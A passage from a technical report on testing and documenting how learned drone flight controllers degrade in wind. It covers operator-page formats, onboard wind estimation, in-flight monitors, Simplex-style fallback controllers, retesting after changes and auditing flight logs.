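| Failure boundary | Given | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |
| Baseline tuning | Described | Gains listed, tuning method omitted | Described | Factory controller, no retuning described |
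| Exclusions and special cases | Rules for ending a flight given | Cap on wind speed disclosed | Warm-up lap left out of the scores | Slower extra run disclosed |

Only Huang looked for a failure boundary, and the results show why the operator's page has to name the aircraft. On the 27-gram drone, the mean wind at which half of the learned policies' flights crashed was between 7.4 and 8.9 m/s, depending on the training wind. On the racing drone, the crash rate stayed below 20 per cent up to 12 m/s, the strongest wind tested.

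A reader could use the results of Tasim and Sun or O'Connell and colleagues to fill in the error columns of an operator's page, but not the failure column. Habel and colleagues report real failures, but they did not raise the wind in steps, so a reader cannot sort their results into bands. Ten flights per course are also too few to set an operating limit.

Their results table also shows why exclusions and definitions belong next to the numbers. The PID controller's tracking error on the four-fan course covers only the time before each crash. On another course, the controller's entry for the closest distance to a gate gives a tracking error instead. Footnotes disclose both, but anyone who copied the numbers without the footnotes would misreport them.

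O'Connell and colleagues plot error against wind speed and shade the part of the plot beyond the training winds. This good practice takes almost no effort and lets readers quickly see which results test the controller in unfamiliar conditions.

### A single limit, bands or a full curve

A single wind limit works best when performance hardly changes until it drops sharply, and when every operator has the same task. Huang's racing drone comes close to this within the tested range. Its crash rate did not rise steadily with the wind, so three wind bands would have had similar figures. A single limit is also the quickest to check when an operator is short of time.

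The drawback is that users have to guess what happens near the limit. *Boater Safety*, a survey of 166 recreational boaters around Puget Sound in Washington State, asked how far they expected the real weather to differ from a single-value forecast, and found that they already understood such a forecast is uncertain. Drone crews may treat a single wind limit the same way. If the limit is 10 m/s, one crew might assume that 9 is nearly as risky, and another that 11 is probably fine.

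Bands are better when performance worsens well inside the operating range and operators have different tasks, as with the grocer and the clinic. They fit on one page, and each can have its own instruction. But they create artificial steps at their edges. Forecasts of 7.9 and 8.1 m/s describe practically the same wind, yet the delivery drone's failure figure triples between them. A crew whose forecast is close to an edge should use the figures for the windier band.

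A full curve is most useful to someone who sets their own limit or calculates a site's yearly failure rate. Suppose the delivery drone's annex reports 20 failures in 3,000 simulated flights at 9 m/s, with an upper limit of 10 in 1,000 on the failure rate, and an error that exceeds 95 centimetres 1 per cent of the time. Failures would cost the clinic at most £20 per flight on average, and the drone would need a pad only 2.2 metres wide. With the curve, the clinic could have flown on the day it sent the van, though with little margin if the wind was stronger than forecast.

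The curve requires more tests than the bands do, and a smooth line can suggest more than the maker actually knows. A table of the tested winds with their intervals avoids that problem. A report can also combine the formats, with the limit and the bands on the operator's page and the curve in the annex.

### Would operators read it?

Some operators would ignore the figures, and an experiment on wind warnings suggests how a maker could reduce the number who do. In *The Effect of Probabilistic Information on Threshold Forecasts*, Joslyn, Pak and colleagues (2007) asked ten atmospheric science students to forecast the wind at four places around Puget Sound and decide whether to issue a warning for winds above 20 knots (10.3 m/s). For half of the forecasts, the students had a colour-coded chart that divided the probability of such winds into six ranges.

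Without the chart, the students issued too many warnings when strong wind was very unlikely and too few when it was almost certain. The chart reduced both errors. With it, they issued warnings 38 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent without it, and were no worse at telling windy periods from calm ones. With only ten participants, these overall differences did not quite reach statistical significance.

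The difficulties are as relevant to drone crews as the benefits. In a trial run, several participants ignored the chart because they thought it was no use for their forecast. Joslyn and colleagues then required everyone to write down the probability range for each place and time. Even so, participants read the chart differently in 26 of 128 cases. The chart did not label the forecast sites, and some of its coloured areas were small and hard to tell apart.

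These problems are simple to fix on an operator's page. The maker can print the numbers in each band instead of relying on colours, and put the instruction in the same row. The operator can require the crew to write the band and its failure figure in the pre-flight log, much as the students had to write down the ranges.

The students had training in forecasting, which many drone crews lack. But *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions* (Joslyn, 2021) reports that numerical estimates such as "30% chance" help a broad range of people decide when to take precautions, whatever their education. The format still has to suit the decision, which favours bands with instructions over a curve for a crew about to take off. None of these studies included drone operators, so a maker should try the page on a few crews before publishing it.

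### Would a published boundary invite risk?

The delivery drone's operating limit is 10 m/s and its failure boundary is 12 m/s. A crew under pressure might treat the 2 m/s between them as spare capacity, especially since some pilots of crewed aircraft already treat the demonstrated crosswind as guidance rather than a limit.

The gap allows for a forecast that turns out to be too low, though, which matters because the drag on a hovering drone is 44 per cent higher at 12 m/s than at 10 m/s. Hiding the boundary would not remove the pressure to fly, and a crew that exceeds an unexplained limit a few times without trouble may decide that the maker was overcautious. A crew that reads on the page that at least 1 flight in 20 fails at 12 m/s knows what it would be risking.

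It is unclear whether publishing the boundary would make crews more or less careful, and it probably depends on the crew. A maker that sells mainly to hobbyists could reasonably put the boundary in the annex and print only the limit and the bands. A company that runs its own fleet needs the boundary more, because it has to decide how much margin to leave for forecast errors at each site.

### Would makers train to the test winds?

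Makers will train for any test that affects sales. This benefits operators if it leads makers to cover a wider range of wind speeds, eddy sizes and vertical gusts, but it does harm if they train a policy on the tester's own wind recordings.

A tester can publish the statistics of the test winds but generate the recordings only after the maker has finalized the software. Each new software version needs fresh recordings, since the maker may have learned from the previous results. Generating them need not take much computing time. Huang's first large-eddy simulation produced five minutes of usable wind in about 1.2 hours on one consumer graphics card. The ten-minute record for the final tests took about 20 hours on 16 processor threads.

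Fresh recordings do not help if the published range omits conditions that operators will meet. If every test uses flat, open ground, for example, makers have no reason to train for the air behind a warehouse. The report should then list flying behind buildings among the uses not covered.

### Is testing to failure too expensive?

The delivery drone fails a test flight when it strays 3 metres from its path. In a real flight, a safety pilot can take over at that point, so a failure does not have to end in a crash. Most of the search for the boundary can also be done in simulation. Huang describes 25 training runs and 7,290 test flights as manageable on desktop hardware. Finding the delivery drone's boundary takes another 6,000 simulated flights, at 11 and 12 m/s.

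Showing that the simulator is accurate is the expensive part, because real flights in moderate wind cannot confirm a failure rate at 12 m/s. The cost objection is therefore strongest for large aircraft, which do not fit in a fan array and are too valuable to risk in strong wind. If their simulator has not been checked much, a simulated boundary may mislead readers more than it helps them.

In that case the maker should write "not found up to 9 m/s" and give the number of real flights at that speed. This requires no extra flights. An operator with a forecast of 10 m/s would know that the maker has no flight evidence for that wind.

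## Warning operators in flight and keeping the report current

A drone that takes off in a forecast wind of 7 m/s may meet stronger wind ten minutes later or 50 metres higher. The wind bands on the operator's page help during flight only if the drone can measure the wind around it or at least detect that it is flying worse than expected.

### Measuring the wind from the drone

An onboard anemometer can measure wind directly, but the propellers disturb its readings. Senthil Kumar, Chan and Yeow (2026), in *Vehicle-State-Aware Confidence Estimation for Direct Wind Sensing on a Multirotor*, mounted one on a mast above a six-rotor drone, and running the propellers still changed its reading by between −2.13 and +1.72 m/s. They therefore give readings less weight when the drone is moving, using a confidence score that marked 98.8 per cent of the readings taken during sideways flight as unreliable.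 They had no second wind sensor for comparison, so this result shows that the score detects motion, not that those readings were wrong.

Anemometers are also heavy. One commercial sensor adds 780 grams to a DJI Matrice 300, according to *Design and Implementation of a High-Precision Wind-Estimation UAV with Onboard Sensors* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2025).

The alternative is to infer the wind from the way the drone responds to it. Udagedara and Bisheban (2026), in *Realtime Wind Estimation using Low Cost Quadrotor Uncrewed Aerial Vehicles*, set out the steps. The accelerometer measures the acceleration from every force except gravity. Software subtracts the acceleration that the thrust should produce and multiplies the remainder by the drone's mass, which gives the drag force *F*. The drag formula then gives the relative wind:

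v = √(2F / (ρC_dA))

The relative wind points the same way as the drag. Adding the drone's velocity over the ground gives the wind itself.

Because of the square root, sensor errors matter most in light wind. For the 2.59 kg quadrotor from earlier sections, an accelerometer error of 0.05 m/s² makes a 3 m/s wind look like 3.8 m/s, but a 12 m/s wind look like only 12.2 m/s.

Yu and colleagues also estimate the force first, but they convert it to wind speed using wind tunnel measurements at up to 8 m/s. They hung a 105-gram grooved cylinder under the drone to increase its drag. The table compares their results with those of Folk, who flew a small quadrotor among boxes in fan wind, and with the simulated flights in *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor*.

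| Study | Conditions | RMS error in wind |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Smooth tunnel wind, 10 m/s | 0.06 m/s |
| Yu and colleagues | Outdoor hover | 0.22–0.28 m/s |
| Yu and colleagues | Outdoor free flight | 0.37–0.46 m/s |
| Folk | Fan wind among boxes | About 0.8 m/s |
| Tasim and Sun | Simulated level flight | 1.05 m/s at any moment, 0.40 m/s averaged over a flight |
| Tasim and Sun | Simulated climb to 600 m | 1.56 m/s at any moment |

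The tunnel figure is encouraging because 10 m/s was beyond the calibration range, but smooth air is an easy test. In the turbulent air of Tasim and Sun's tests, the error at any moment grew from 0.58 m/s in the lightest winds to 1.24 m/s above 16 m/s. The outdoor figures may slightly overstate the error, because the reference anemometer stood several metres from the drone, where the wind may have been different.

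Accuracy also depends on the aircraft. Folk calculates an uncertainty of 0.28 m/s in a single reading for a 30-gram quadrotor and 0.82 m/s for a 4.2 kg drone, because wind accelerates the heavier one less. A maker should therefore measure the error on its own drone.

### Subtracting the error from the limit

The warning has to come before the estimate reaches the limit, since the estimate may be too low. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, this threshold misses a wind at the limit only 5 per cent of the time:

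warning threshold = limit − 1.64 × RMS error

The limit has to apply at the drone's height. For the delivery drone described earlier, the middle band ends at a forecast wind of 8 m/s, which corresponds to 10.3 m/s at 60 metres. The warning should come at 9.6 m/s if the estimator's error is 0.46 m/s, but at 9.0 m/s, equivalent to a forecast of 7 m/s, if the error is 0.8 m/s. A less accurate estimator therefore leaves the operator fewer days to fly.

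If the software doesn't account for a parcel, the error in its wind estimate can use up the whole margin. For example, if the estimator multiplies acceleration by the empty drone's mass of 6 kg while the drone is carrying a compact 1 kg parcel, the estimate will be about 7 per cent too low, and a 10.3 m/s wind will read as 9.6 m/s. The software needs the loaded mass before each flight, and also a new drag area if the parcel is bulky.

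The bands refer to ten-minute averages, so comparing them with an estimate that changes every second would set off warnings in ordinary gusts. A one-minute running average prevents most of these warnings, but if the wind jumps from 9 to 12 m/s, that average takes 20 seconds to pass 10 m/s. Filtering inside the estimator adds more delay. Yu and colleagues cut this delay by 3.4 seconds at 10 m/s by smoothing less in stronger wind.

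### Three kinds of warning

A drone can monitor the wind, the inputs to its network, or its own flying.

| Warning | Catches | Misses | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured wind outside the training range | Mean wind stronger than in training | Small vortices, new payloads, faults in the policy | Seconds to a minute after the wind changes, often before the drone flies badly |
| Network inputs unlike the training data | New combinations of lean, speed and commands | Bad commands in response to familiar inputs | Within seconds of the inputs changing |
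| Rising tracking error or saturation | Most problems that affect the flight, whatever the cause | Errors in the position estimate | After the drone has started to fly badly |

The wind warning is the easiest for a crew to use, because they can look up the measured wind on the operator's page, but it covers the fewest kinds of disturbance. Zhou and colleagues tested their adaptive controller with a swinging payload of 20 per cent of the drone's mass, and with the extra lift near the ground switching on and off. A wind threshold would not detect either change. Counting how often an adapted parameter reaches its limit would be an additional warning that is easy to add.

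Monitoring the network's inputs covers more kinds of change, but an unfamiliar input is not always dangerous. In Coursey and colleagues' outdoor flights, such a monitor would have given many warnings about a difference in heading that barely affected the drone's path.

Warnings based on the drone's own flying are more relevant but leave little time to react. *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (van Beers, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor based on the fact that a system close to instability recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which makes successive readings more alike. The monitor measures the differences in rotor speed and computes the correlation between successive readings. This correlation approaches 1 as control fails. Used alone, it gave too many false alarms, so the monitor also compares it with its values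 in normal flight and averages the results of several detectors.

The data covered four quadrotors and 91 real losses of control. The monitor gave up to 0.9 seconds' warning before the drone rolled or pitched past 90 degrees. In the main dataset, the cause was an extremely fast spin, not wind, but the same monitor detected sudden uncontrolled climbs on other drones, indoors and outdoors, without retuning. It is designed to detect growing instability, so it might not react to a drone that drifts smoothly downwind at its lean limit.

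*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that lets the user limit the share of dangerous flights it misses. The monitor predicts the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead and compares the prediction with earlier safe and unsafe simulated flights. The alarm threshold comes from ranking the scores of the known unsafe flights. In simulated manoeuvres with uncertain aerodynamics, the share of missed failures stayed below the chosen limit.

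With *N* unsafe flights for calibration, the lowest miss rate this method can guarantee is 1/(*N* + 1), or about 2 per cent for the 50 flights that Feldman and colleagues used. The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms. It also assumes that future flights resemble the calibration flights, so it may fail in unfamiliar wind, when the crew most needs a warning. A simpler monitor, which compared the predicted sideways acceleration directly with its limit, distinguished safe flights from unsafe ones at least as well. A drone maker with a clear limit on position error could therefore start by predicting that error.

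### How many false alarms a crew will get

A monitor that checks once a second and gives a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of checks will produce 3.6 false alarms an hour, or more than one in a 20-minute flight. Dangerous wind is much rarer. If it occurs once in 50 flight hours and the monitor detects it 95 per cent of the time, the crew will get 180 false alarms and about one real alarm in those 50 hours, and will probably learn to ignore them all.

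Requiring three alarms in a row reduces false warnings, but by less than it first appears, because successive checks share the same gust and much of the same sensor data. If each false alarm has a 50 per cent chance of continuing into the next second, three in a row will occur about once every two hours, compared with about once in 280,000 hours if the checks were independent. The rule also delays every real warning by two seconds.

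In this example, at least half the alarms will be real only if the monitor gives no more than about one false alarm every 50 hours. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 150 hours without a false alarm. Those hours should include gusty but safe flights, because a monitor tested only in calm air will seem more reliable than it is.

The response should depend on how disruptive a false alarm would be. A warning about the wind or the inputs can just prompt the crew to check the operator's page. An automatic change of controller interrupts the flight, so it should require stronger evidence, such as a growing position error together with little remaining thrust.

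### Switching to a simpler controller

A crew cannot act on a warning of less than a second, so software has to respond. Run-time assurance means monitoring a controller in flight and replacing it before it causes harm. The usual design, called Simplex, has three parts. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), a paper on deep learning systems, lists them as a high-performance controller without safety guarantees, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them.

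*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller doesn't have to do everything the learned controller can. On a drone, it might only stop, hover and land.

The switch to the safe controller has to happen while the drone still has control authority, because the safe controller uses the same motors. Suppose the 2.59 kg quadrotor is drifting downwind at 3 m/s when the safe controller takes over and leans it 35 degrees into the wind. If we ignore the time needed to tilt, the drone stops after 0.8 metres in a 12 m/s wind, 1.1 metres in a 20 m/s wind and 2.8 metres in a 26 m/s wind. In winds above about 28 m/s, it cannot stop. Switching a second later adds at least 3 metres.

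The monitor can therefore add the stopping distance to the drift expected before the switch, and switch before the total exceeds the distance to the nearest obstacle. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes a more general method, reachability analysis, in which software calculates how the system could behave in the near future.

A simple fallback controller may be less safe than the learned controller it replaces. In Tasim and Sun's system, the obvious fallback is the PD controller that remains when the learned corrections are switched off. In winds beyond the training range, the PD controller strayed more than 15 metres in 5 of 90 simulated test cases, while the learned controller stayed within 4 metres in all of them, so switching could have made those flights worse. For Huang's 27-gram drone, by contrast, the geometric controller would have been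 a good fallback, because it crashed much less often than the learned policies in 8 m/s turbulence.

The fallback therefore needs its own degradation curve, and it should fly an easier task than the one that caused the problem. On a survey flight, it could abandon the upwind leg. If the fallback has an integral term, the software should set that term from the drone's lean at the moment of switching. Starting the term at zero would level the drone and let the wind carry it away. Switching cannot fix a bad position estimate if both controllers rely on it.

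Returning to the learned controller needs a stricter condition than leaving it, or the drone may switch back and forth with every gust. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) allows the return only when the system is safe and stable. For a drone, that could mean a full minute with low error and wind well below the warning threshold.

### Changes that call for new tests

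A degradation report describes one aircraft with one version of its software. The table suggests the minimum a maker or operator should do after a change.

| Change | What may differ | New tests |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Any part of the degradation curve | The full test sequence, in new wind recordings |
| Other software update | Delays, position estimates, lean limits | Old and new versions in the same simulated winds, then real flights near the top of each band |
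| New propellers | Thrust, response time, wind estimates | Thrust measurements, then flights in calm and strong wind |
| New payload | Mass, drag, balance, spare thrust | Lean and thrust at several airspeeds, then flights in the highest permitted band |
| New site | Gusts, vortices, share of windy days | Wind measurements at the site, tests in similar air, and a new estimate of the site's failure rate |

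Retraining needs the most testing, even if the developer changes only the random seed, because two policies trained the same way can differ in reliability. After a smaller change, the developer can keep the old figures if the new results stay within a margin set in advance. That margin has to apply at the top of the operating range as well as on average, since a small loss of thrust may not matter until the wind is strong.

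The monitors need checking too. Van Beers and colleagues' method compares each flight with normal flights, and new propellers may change what is normal, so an old threshold could give constant alarms or none.

### Testing the curve with flight logs

Operators can use every routine flight to test the published curve. For each flight, they record the software version, payload, estimated wind, tracking error, smallest remaining control authority and any failure. They then sort the flights by wind speed and compare them with the report. Comparing tracking errors gives a result sooner than comparing failures, because every flight produces an error measurement.

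In a large fleet, failures can still show that a reported figure is wrong. The delivery drone's page gives a rate of at most 6 failures per 1,000 flights in the middle band, or an average of 12 in 2,000. Even at that rate, 2,000 independent flights would produce 20 or more failures only about 2 per cent of the time. An operator who sees 20 has good reason to question the report and ask the maker to investigate.

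Errors in the wind estimate can make a controller appear to perform better in strong wind than it does. Suppose 1,000 flights take place in a 9 m/s wind and 50 in an 11 m/s wind, and the estimates have a typical error of 0.8 m/s. About 106 of the 9 m/s flights and 45 of the 11 m/s flights will appear to have met more than 10 m/s, so most of the results labelled as strong wind will come from lighter wind. Averaging the estimate over each flight reduces this mislabelling. If it halves the typical error, only about 6 of the 9 m/s flights will be labelled as strong wind.

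Cancelled flights cause a larger problem because they leave few flights near the limit in the log, and those few tend to come from the easier windy days. Suppose a site plans 100 flights in the highest band. The crew makes 20 of them in steady wind, where 1 per cent of flights fail, and cancels 80 in gusty wind, where 4 per cent would have failed. The log will show a failure rate of about 1 per cent, but the rate for all 100 would have been 3.4 per cent. A manager who relaxes the cancellation rule because of the log would send crews into gusty wind, where the failure rate is higher than the logged rate.

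Run-time assurance can hide a learned controller's failures. If the safe controller takes over and lands the drone, the log may show a safe landing even though the learned controller failed. Operators should count these takeovers separately.

A record of each cancelled flight, with its forecast and the reason, shows how much strong wind is missing from the log, but not how the drone would have flown in it. To learn how it flies in such wind, the maker has to schedule test flights near the drone's wind limit on days when delivery crews would not fly, over open ground and with a safety pilot.
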